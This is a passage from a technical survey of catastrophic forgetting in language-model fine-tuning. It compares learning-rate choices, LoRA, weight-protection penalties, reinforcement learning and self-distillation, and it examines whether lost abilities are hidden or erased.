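Some separate evidence supports starting with a low learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* found that raising the learning rate for OLMo-1 1B changed the model's internal features more than it lowered the training loss, and that most of this effect arose early in training. Capping the size of the gradient is not an adequate substitute for a better schedule. When Prashant and colleagues cut the cap to a hundredth of its usual value, Qwen3-4B's average drop in score on general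 tests only shrank from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA permits only low-rank changes to the weights, which might help preserve the original model's abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or maths with each method, using ranks of 16, 64 and 256 for LoRA, and searched for the best learning rate for each method separately. They measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and school science.

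"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" reports that, when trained on programming instructions, LoRA at low ranks learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. LoRA scored 35.8% on HumanEval at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the training data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. On tests of earlier abilities, the average score was 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval, with 49.8%, and still forgot less.

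The results for maths were different. LoRA at rank 256 almost matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K, at 63.4% against 64.2%, but after 16 passes it had forgotten nearly as much. When Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at similar GSM8K scores, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When they trained on billions of tokens of ordinary code or mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at every rank.

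Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA sometimes forgot more than full fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA usually forgot less at equal accuracy, so its advantage did not come only from learning less. But when they varied the learning rate on one task, rank-8 LoRA forgot more at high rates. LoRA also forgot earlier tasks faster when they trained one model on all six in sequence.

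They explain this with singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a set of directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to the parent's strongest directions. LoRA often adds strong new directions that resemble none of the parent's, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and models with more of them forgot more. To test whether they cause forgetting, the researchers took a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths and cut the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%.

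The scale of LoRA's additions affects forgetting, as does their rank. LoRA multiplies the additions by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting the trainer chooses. Models with α = 2r forgot less than models with α fixed at 8, although both learned the target tasks equally well. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied a simplified model theoretically in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* and found signs that forgetting begins once the additions exceed a certain size.

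These results help explain why other comparisons disagree. Lin and colleagues gave LoRA the same low learning rates as full fine-tuning, and it averaged only 18% and 27% on MedCalc. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate, so their experiment shows little about how much LoRA forgets once it has learned a task. Gemma's general score with LoRA was exactly 12.41% at both rates, which suggests that something went wrong in those runs. A shared learning rate may also explain why LoRA forgot more in Marek and colleagues' experiment. Prashant and colleagues searched a higher range for LoRA, starting at 0.0002. LoRA then nearly matched plain SFT on the author questions and forgot somewhat less, but it still lost 7.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 5.3 with Llama-3-8B.

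A trainer using LoRA should tune its learning rate separately, set α to twice the rank, and raise the rank until the model can reach the target score. The model may then forget less than it would with full fine-tuning, but the trainer still has to test for forgetting.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

LoRA limits the form of an update without checking which weights the old abilities need. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does check. It trains on

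new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ* is its value in the parent, and Fᵢ is its importance to the old task. To estimate Fᵢ, the trainer runs the parent on old examples, computes the gradient of the log-probability for each one, and averages the squares of the gradients. Important weights then stay close to their values in the parent, while unimportant ones can move freely. The method needs old examples to measure importance, but it doesn't train on them.

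In the two-weight example from the first section, the old-task loss is 4a², so its curvature is 8 for a and zero for b. With those values as the importances and λ = 1, the penalty is 4a², the same as the old-task loss. Training ends at a = 0 and b = 1, which solves both tasks. An unweighted penalty penalizes changes to a and b equally, so the model learns less of the new task and still gets worse at the old one.

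That may be why unweighted penalties have helped little in practice. In the MedCalc experiments, an unweighted penalty raised general performance by only 1.5 points at the high learning rate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applied an importance-weighted penalty to LoRA and preserved about four points more of the parent's performance than LoRA alone. Measuring importance on a broader set of examples reduced forgetting further. A stronger penalty also slowed or limited learning.

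Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) protects whole directions instead of individual weights, and needs no old examples. It applies singular value decomposition to each weight matrix before training and assumes that the strongest directions support the parent's abilities. It then removes from each update G any part that lies along them:

allowed update = (I − UUᵀ) G (I − VVᵀ)

The columns of U are the protected output directions, the columns of V are the protected input directions, and I is the identity matrix. If a matrix has two output directions and OSFT protects the first, an update with components (3, 4) along those directions becomes (0, 4).

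The software company Red Hat, which includes OSFT in its training library, suggests protecting about 70% of the directions at first. It reports an experiment in which Llama-2-7B-Chat learned eight tasks in sequence. Average accuracy was 48.4% with OSFT and 23.0% with standard fine-tuning. The difference mostly reflects how well the model retained each new task while learning the next, and it doesn't show how OSFT compares with a well-chosen learning rate on a single task. The MedCalc and FINCH results show that adjusting the learning rate can prevent much of the forgetting, although Red Hat states that this can't fix the problem.

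Both methods choose what to protect before training starts, and that choice can become outdated. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that changing the weights rotates the directions that safety training depends on, so an update that would be harmless at the start can be harmful later.

This problem could be serious. Suppose the old-task loss in the two-weight example is instead 4(a − b²)². Its curvature at the starting point is the same as before, so a method that measures importance there would again protect a and leave b free. If the method holds a at zero, training moves b to 1, where the old-task loss is 4. Plain SFT would have stopped at a = b = ½, where the old-task loss is 0.25. Remeasuring importance during training might avoid this, but it would take more computation.

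### Do these methods improve the trade-off or only slow it down?

A method can appear to reduce forgetting because the model has learned less. In the original two-weight example, plain SFT keeps a and b equal at any workable learning rate. So when the new-task loss has fallen to 0.02, the old-task loss is 0.64, whether training took ten steps or a thousand. Lowering the rate, stopping early or adding an unweighted penalty only changes how far the model moves along the same curve of old-task loss against new-task loss.

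*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) reports the same pattern in real models and calls it trajectory lock-in. Under fixed training conditions, runs on a narrow task followed a shared curve of target-task loss against general performance. Many methods meant to stabilise training mainly changed how fast the model moved along that curve. Runs left the curve only when their updates turned towards directions in which the loss had lower curvature. Models whose weights had moved equally far could lose very different amounts of general performance.

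Update direction also mattered in other experiments. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned models on science and translation with KL penalties of different strengths. Strengthening the penalty preserved more general ability but reduced learning, so changing the strength mostly moved the model along the same trade-off. Among models that had drifted equally far from their parents, those with different update directions had clearly different accuracy.

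The MedCalc averages can be used to roughly test three other methods. Plain SFT at the two learning rates gives two points, and a straight line between them predicts the general score for any MedCalc score in between. The table compares this prediction with each method's actual general score at the high rate. FLOW gives less weight to whole examples that are hard for the parent model.

| Method at the high rate | MedCalc | General | General score predicted from plain SFT |
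|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted penalty | 55.5 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| FLOW | 55.3 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| TALR | 54.2 | 50.2 | 59.3 |

None of the three did better than the line, which is what lock-in would predict. The test is too imprecise to show that TALR is worse, because a one-point change on MedCalc, which is within the noise, changes the prediction by about 13 points.

FINCH looks like an exception. In all six settings, it scored 8 to 12 points higher than plain SFT on general tests, and its target score was either higher or within 0.2 points. LoRA at rank 256 also had a real advantage on code, but not on maths. Lowering the learning rate alone may help too. Gemma scored about the same on MedCalc at both rates, but 41 points higher on general tests at the lower one. In a real model, large steps can overshoot and leave the path that small steps would follow, so the learning rate can affect where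 training ends up.

Checkpoint selection could exaggerate these advantages. Lin et al. and Prashant et al. both kept the checkpoint that scored best on the target task. If plain SFT learns the task quickly and then improves only slightly over many more passes, its best checkpoint may come late, after a lot of avoidable forgetting.

To avoid this problem, a trainer can compare methods at the same target score instead of after the same number of steps:

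1. Train with plain SFT at several learning rates, and test both target and general performance at frequent checkpoints.
2. Do the same for each alternative method, tuning its own settings.
3. Choose a target score that the product needs, and find where each run first reaches it, interpolating between checkpoints if necessary.
4. Compare the general scores at those points, and repeat the closest comparisons with different random seeds.

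Suppose plain SFT scores 70 on the target task and 75 on general tests after 200 steps, 78 and 70 after 400, and 82 and 60 after 1,000. Another method scores 74 and 72.5 after 1,000 steps, so its general score is 12.5 points higher than plain SFT's at the same step count. But plain SFT also scored about 74 and 72.5 roughly halfway between its first two checkpoints. The other method therefore preserves no more general performance at the same target score, and the trainer could have matched it by stopping plain SFT after about 300 steps.

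## Training on the model's own outputs

The previous section's methods change how the model learns from the training answers, but a trainer can instead change where the answers come from. A demonstration from a person or another model may use wording, formatting or reasoning that the parent would almost never produce, and learning to reproduce it can move the model far from its parent. An answer sampled from the model itself is something it already tends to write. Such answers can serve as replay, as described earlier, and can also teach the target task.

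### Two training objectives

SFT and policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, have similar losses:

SFT loss = −average of log π(y | x), with answers y from the corpus

policy-gradient loss = −average of A(x, y) · log π(y | x), with answers y sampled from the model

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for question x. The advantage A is positive for answers that score better than the model's other attempts and negative for worse ones. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a standard method of this kind. It samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If two of eight attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. (Some versions then divide by the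 spread of the scores.)

SFT keeps changing the model until it reproduces the demonstrations. GRPO stops changing the model once every attempt succeeds, whatever form the answers take, because all the advantages are then zero.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The parent model gives A a much higher probability than B, but every demonstration uses B.

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from parent |
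|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| After learning from its own correct answers | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| After SFT on the demonstrations | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both trained models always answer correctly, but the first keeps A and B in their original ratio of three to one. The last column is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each answer by the trained model's probability. The forward version, used in the first section's example, weights each answer by the parent's probability and would be infinite here because both trained models give C zero probability.

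### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, among solutions that always succeed, the first one in the table is closest to the parent. It also proves that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution under idealised conditions, which real neural networks do not fully meet.

The researchers compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry, and tool use (choosing the right software function for a user's request). For SFT, larger models wrote the maths and chemistry solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. GRPO rewarded the model for success, with no KL penalty. In a fourth experiment, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator, then tested whether it could still open and close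 drawers.

The methods were compared at equal target scores by training dozens of models with different settings and plotting each method's best trade-offs between target score and general performance. The language models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their performance on six general tests as their target scores rose. Those trained with SFT lost more as their target scores rose, most steeply in maths. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

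To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough to run hundreds of times. A small network received an image of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

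A fitted curve using the forward KL divergence from the parent, measured only on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). SFT and GRPO runs fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with an R² of 0.34, or 0.58 when weighted by importance to the old task, as in elastic weight consolidation. Changes in the network's internal activations gave an R² of at most 0.55.

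In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. This fit is weaker but still useful, because a trainer can measure the divergence without testing earlier abilities. The divergence does not show which ability has suffered, so it does not replace those tests.

If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its answers are close to the parent's. The researchers tested this by constructing ideal labels for the digit task. For each picture, they took the parent's probabilities, set those of the wrong digits to zero, and scaled the rest up to total 100%. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities forgot even less than GRPO. SFT on labels from a network already trained with GRPO did about as well as GRPO. In this small network, the choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. The researchers did not run the ideal-label test on language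 models, where nobody can list every correct answer.

GRPO differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and uses incorrect answers as well as correct ones. On the chemistry task, a version that used only the model's correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used other models' correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the current model during training.

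### How general is the result?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models on instruction following, on MMLU, or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. The losses below are average drops, in points, on the other tasks, which included maths and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

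| Parent | Target task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The average loss was 25.4 points after SFT and 0.5 after GRPO. In open-ended chat, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

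Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but lost only 1.5 points on average. Chen and colleagues therefore also attribute the benefit to on-policy data.

They list the same learning rates for SFT and GRPO, which avoids one weakness of the maths experiment by Huan and colleagues. But neither this study nor *RL's Razor* tried SFT on a language model at a learning rate of 0.000001, which preserved so much general performance in the MedCalc experiments. Their lowest rates were 5 and 10 times higher. Better-tuned SFT might narrow the gap, though when Chen and colleagues lowered the rate in one test, the model forgot less but still missed the target score after ten passes.

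The two studies disagree more about KL divergence. In 18 runs with two small models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting (an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit). But this figure pools three tasks with very different KL values. In the SFT runs, they ranged from 3 to 48 on MMLU and from about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown. Calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, although each task has only six runs. KL divergence therefore looks more useful for comparing runs on the same task than for comparing different tasks.

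The same experiments complicate the result with ideal labels. In a variant called Self-SFT, the parent answered each question five times and the model trained on the correct answers, which come from the closest correct distribution, like the ideal labels in the digit task. But the smallest Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

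Self-SFT moved the model much further from its parent than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 39 compared with 4, even though the parent wrote every answer used in Self-SFT. One likely reason is that Self-SFT trains repeatedly on a few samples, in this case at a high learning rate, which makes those answers far more probable than they were under the parent.

Training on fresh answers from the model helps limit forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, the current model answers the training questions again at the start of each pass, then trains on its correct answers with ordinary SFT. In tests with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's score on the target task and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Iterative-SFT needs new answers only once per pass instead of at every step.

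On-policy training does not guarantee retention. Chen and colleagues simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. When the simulated model had only one curve to cover both, simulated reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than simulated SFT. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but it also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already produced.

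### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

Many trainers have demonstrations but no way to score new answers automatically. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. It uses one model as both student and teacher:

1. The student receives only the question and writes an answer.
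2. The teacher receives the question, a demonstration, and an instruction to give a response of its own. It does not write anything, but computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's answer.
3. The loss measures the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities at each token, and a gradient step brings the student closer to the teacher.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, typically by 1 to 5% of the difference, and the process repeats with another question.

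If the student gives the correct tool name a probability of 30% and the teacher, which has the demonstration in its prompt, gives it 95%, the update raises the student's probability. Where the demonstration makes no difference to the next word, their probabilities are nearly equal and the student barely changes.

The method works only if the demonstration improves the teacher without making it too different from the original model. In tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 42% of examples without a demonstration and on all of them with one in the prompt. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

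The table shows accuracy on each target task and the average on the six general tests from *RL's Razor*. The repair stage distils the parent's behaviour back into the SFT model, as a later section describes.

| Method | Chemistry | General | Tool use | General | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
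| SFT, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on all three tasks and lost at most one point on the general average. Instruction following, one part of that average, fell more. After the chemistry training, the IFEval score dropped from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with SFT. The lowest SFT learning rate in the search was 0.000005, so the SFT baselines may again have forgotten more than necessary.

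When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on the three tasks in sequence, SDFT preserved each skill while the model learned the next, but SFT did not.

They also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. Before this fine-tuning, the model could not answer any of the test questions.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
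|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Parent with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. If the parent's attempts at such a question were all wrong, GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. SDFT could still learn because the teacher's prompt contained the article and the answer. When the prompt contained only the article, strict accuracy fell to 75%. These tests measured learning, while the tests of general ability covered only the three skills.

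Training on the student's own attempts also helped. In tool use, SFT on answers written by SDFT's teacher did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a three-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the demonstrations, but it beat SFT by four points with seven billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion. It struggled to turn an ordinary chat model into one that writes out long reasoning. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even with no text in their prompts, and the researchers suppressed this by excluding the first few tokens from the loss.

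### Evidence that self-distillation can forget more

A teacher can also use feedback in place of a demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which puts an error message or one of the model's own successful attempts in the teacher's prompt. In one example, a model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's mainly at the tokens that need correcting. GRPO would instead give every token in the answer the same advantage.

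When Qwen3-8B was trained on competitive programming, it learned more with SDPO than with GRPO and forgot slightly less. Its programming accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Its average score on instruction-following, writing and knowledge tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The difference in forgetting is only 0.6 points, and it was measured after training on a single task.

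In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on four tasks in sequence. The table gives the model's average score on ten tests, which cover the four tasks as well as logic and general knowledge. One SDPO version keeps its teacher fixed, while the other moves the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at every step.

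| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, 5% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (parent) | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Maths | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Then science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Then tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.05 |
| Then coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.02 |

For someone training on a single task, the first stage matters most. In that stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher reached 56.4% on competition maths problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. On the eight tests outside maths, however, its average fell by 0.9 points, while GRPO's rose by 1.7. SDPO on maths did worse still with a Qwen3 model without long reasoning, lowering its score on competition problems from 50.0% to 35.8% and its average over eight tests by 17 points, while GRPO improved both scores.

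The version with the 5% teacher collapsed during the third stage. It endlessly repeated the command that puts a box around a final answer, which the earlier maths and science prompts had required. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student produces the command too often, the teacher takes on the student's weights and makes the command more probable, and the next update reinforces it. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

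SDPO used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which seriously weakens the comparison between them and could explain part of SDPO's extra forgetting. The higher rate does not explain why the 5% teacher did so much worse than the fixed one, since both versions used the same rate.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SDPO moves further from the parent. In the earlier example, suppose a hint containing answer B leads the teacher to give A 25% and B 75%. A student that matches this teacher is always right, but its KL divergence from the parent is 1.47 instead of the minimum of 0.92. The extra 0.55 is exactly the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of the closest correct solution. On-policy sampling doesn't remove it, because the hint still influences the teacher's guidance on the answers the student samples.

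The size of this extra movement depends on the hint and the model, which may be why the studies disagree. SDFT preserved three skills learned in sequence using a slowly moving teacher, but it limited answers to 2,048 tokens. Wang and colleagues allowed about 14,000, and longer answers contain more tokens that have little to do with correctness. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, including the written reasoning in the loss improved results after training on short tool-use tasks but harmed them after training on maths and science. No experiment has isolated the cause of the disagreement.

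### Choosing a method

GRPO requires a reliable way to check answers and a parent model that sometimes succeeds. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A parent that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of producing a correct answer in eight attempts, and a 47% chance in 64, so the trainer should measure the parent's success rate before choosing the group size. When both requirements are met, GRPO has the best evidence of retaining earlier abilities, and Iterative-SFT is a simpler alternative.

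SDFT suits tasks with good demonstrations but no checker. The parent must succeed with a demonstration in its prompt, even if it fails without one, so the trainer should first test this on a few hundred questions. If demonstrations barely improve accuracy, the student can learn little from the teacher. SDPO is an option when a task provides informative feedback, such as error messages, and learning that task quickly matters more than keeping every other ability.

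Both self-distillation methods need a stable teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found that using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, and that a slowly moving average worked slightly better than a fixed teacher. Wang and colleagues had more success in maths by copying the student's weights to the teacher every ten steps and keeping the teacher fixed in between. The trainer should read samples at each checkpoint and stop training if a phrase or formatting command starts to appear more often.

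If the parent fails even with a demonstration in its prompt, these methods provide few correct outputs to train on. The trainer could first use SFT, with replay and a low learning rate, until the model occasionally succeeds, then switch to GRPO if a checker is available.

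## Telling a hidden ability from an erased one

None of the methods covered so far prevents all forgetting, so a fine-tuned model will sometimes fail a test that the original model passed. It may still have the knowledge needed to pass. The nutrition models described earlier almost stopped replying in the user's language, but their scores can't show whether they had lost the ability to write French or had only learned to answer everything in English.

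An ability is hidden if the model no longer shows it but the information behind it is still in the weights. It is erased if fine-tuning has damaged or overwritten that information. A better prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring back a hidden ability. To restore an erased one, the trainer has to teach it again with enough data for the model to relearn it, or go back to the parent's weights. Many lost abilities are partly hidden and partly erased.

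### How new facts hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained small transformers on facts about 4,000 invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. They randomly split the possible answers to each question into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half, without including any of the old facts.

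In the transformer most like an ordinary language model, recall accuracy on group A fell from nearly 100% to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then gradually fell to 75%. Since the model never saw group A again, the recovery must have come from information that survived the first drop. Even at the lowest point, the right answer ranked first within A's half for 97% of the facts. The model was wrong because it now ranked answers from B's half above the right one.

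When the new answers came from both halves, accuracy on the old facts declined slowly instead of collapsing, reaching 94% after 1,000 steps.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues analysed a much simpler memory. Each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for the question:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × part specific to the fact

The shared part is the same for every fact, and α sets how much alike the keys are. The model multiplies a key by a weight matrix to get an internal state, normalises that state, and reads the answer from it. A gradient step that corrects one new fact changes the matrix, so it also moves the state of every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The specific parts are random and barely overlap, which leaves an overlap of about α for every pair. All the old states therefore move together:

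movement of each old state ≈ −α × average error gradient of the new facts

Early in fine-tuning, the new facts all require the same correction, which raises the scores of answers in B's half, and this shift affects every old fact too. Suppose the scores for one person's birthplace are 5 for Boston, which is correct, 3 for the best other town in A's half, and 2 for the best town in B's half. A shift that adds 4 to every town in B's half puts a wrong town first, with a score of 6. Boston still leads A's half by 2, so removing the shift would restore the right answer.

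Normalisation is what later withdraws the shift. It rescales every internal state to the same length. If the part of a state that identifies a fact has length 3, and a shift of length 4 is added at right angles to it, the total length is 5, so rescaling leaves the identifying part with only three fifths of the state's length. At first this helps with the new facts, because their identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned each new fact, those parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in their way. In the simplified model,

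growth of the shift ∝ σ · γ_shared − s · γ_individual

where s is the length of the shift and σ is the length of the identifying part. γ_shared measures how much the shift still helps to pick the right new answers, and γ_individual measures how strongly the identifying parts favour them. Early on, γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Later, γ_individual is positive and γ_shared is close to zero, so the shift shrinks, and the old facts move back along with the new ones.

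Each new fact also moves each old state a little in a direction of its own, because the specific parts of their keys overlap slightly. Nothing in training reverses these small changes, so they accumulate and cause the erosion.

The full sequence needs three conditions: normalisation, keys that share a part, and new answers concentrated in one region. Without normalisation, the simplified model collapsed and never recovered. It forgot only gradually when the keys shared less or the new answers were spread over both halves. Every transformer has normalisation layers, and a single-task corpus probably often meets the other two conditions, because its prompts look alike and its answers cover a narrow range.

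Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. Some of the damage that earlier sections attributed to high rates may therefore have been hidden ability.

### Removing one direction from the update

Palit and colleagues then looked for the same shift in a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B. It recalled 87% of 422 test facts before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it in separate runs on facts about 250 invented people and on facts about real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

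In a pretrained model, old facts appear in many kinds of prompt, so there is no single set of internal states from which to subtract the shift. The researchers removed it from the weights instead:

1. They subtracted the parent's weights from the fine-tuned weights, which gave the update to each of 112 weight matrices.
2. They used singular value decomposition to find the strongest direction in each update.
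3. They removed that direction from the weights and tested the model.
4. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size instead.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
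| | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the strongest direction brought back much of what the model had seemed to forget, even though that direction made up only about 15% of a typical update (measured by squared size). Removing a random direction changed nothing. In the product run, recall had dropped by 32 points by step 400, and removing the strongest direction restored 24 of them, so roughly three quarters of that loss was hidden.

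The edit also removed some of the new learning, so it may have only reversed some of the training. To check, the researchers compared the edited product model with earlier checkpoints that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the ordinary checkpoint recalled 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%.

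More training on the new facts restored recall of old ones only in the run with invented people. In the product run, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that because a product hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a car company, the shift keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so further training doesn't remove it. The two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and the study tested only factual recall in one pretrained model, so the same difference may not appear for skills such as following instructions.

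Preventing the shift would not prevent the erosion. In the simplified model, when the researchers blocked the shared direction throughout training, the collapse disappeared, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.

### Fast suppression and slow decay

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long the hidden stage lasts. They used an artificial grammar in which a symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, giving a sequence of 16 tokens. Every symbol has six possible expansions, or rules, which work like synonyms. The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol, so the model only had to learn to stop using the deleted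 rules.

At the start, half of the rules in the model's output were ones the researchers had deleted, but this share soon fell close to zero. The model still understood the deleted rules when they appeared in its input. Swapping a kept rule for a deleted synonym hardly changed the model's internal state, and it still predicted the rest of the sequence well. Both abilities decayed together, after orders of magnitude more training.

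The two changes depend differently on the learning rate η:

time until the output changes ∝ 1/η

time until the representations decay ∝ 1/η²

The researchers trained with Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all go the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random, because they partly cancel. Moving a distance d therefore takes d/η steps in a constant direction or (d/η)² steps in random directions. The measured times fit a constant direction for the output and random directions for the representations. At a third of the learning rate, the output takes three times as long to change and the representations take nine times as long to decay.

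Two further experiments support this explanation. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression of those tokens was not the cause. When they added a pull towards the parent's weights, the output changed as fast as before, but the representations decayed later or, with a strong enough pull, not at all during the run. Weight decay could make the representations decay sooner.

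These results add to the case for a low learning rate. If a task needs a fixed amount of steady movement, ηt, then the noise is η√t = √(η × ηt), which shrinks with the square root of η. Training at a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as long would reduce the noise by a factor of about 3.2. The results also suggest that a penalty on weight changes may protect more than test scores show. The unweighted penalty in the MedCalc experiments barely improved general scores, but those tests measured only the model's output.

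### Relearning deleted rules and a removed language

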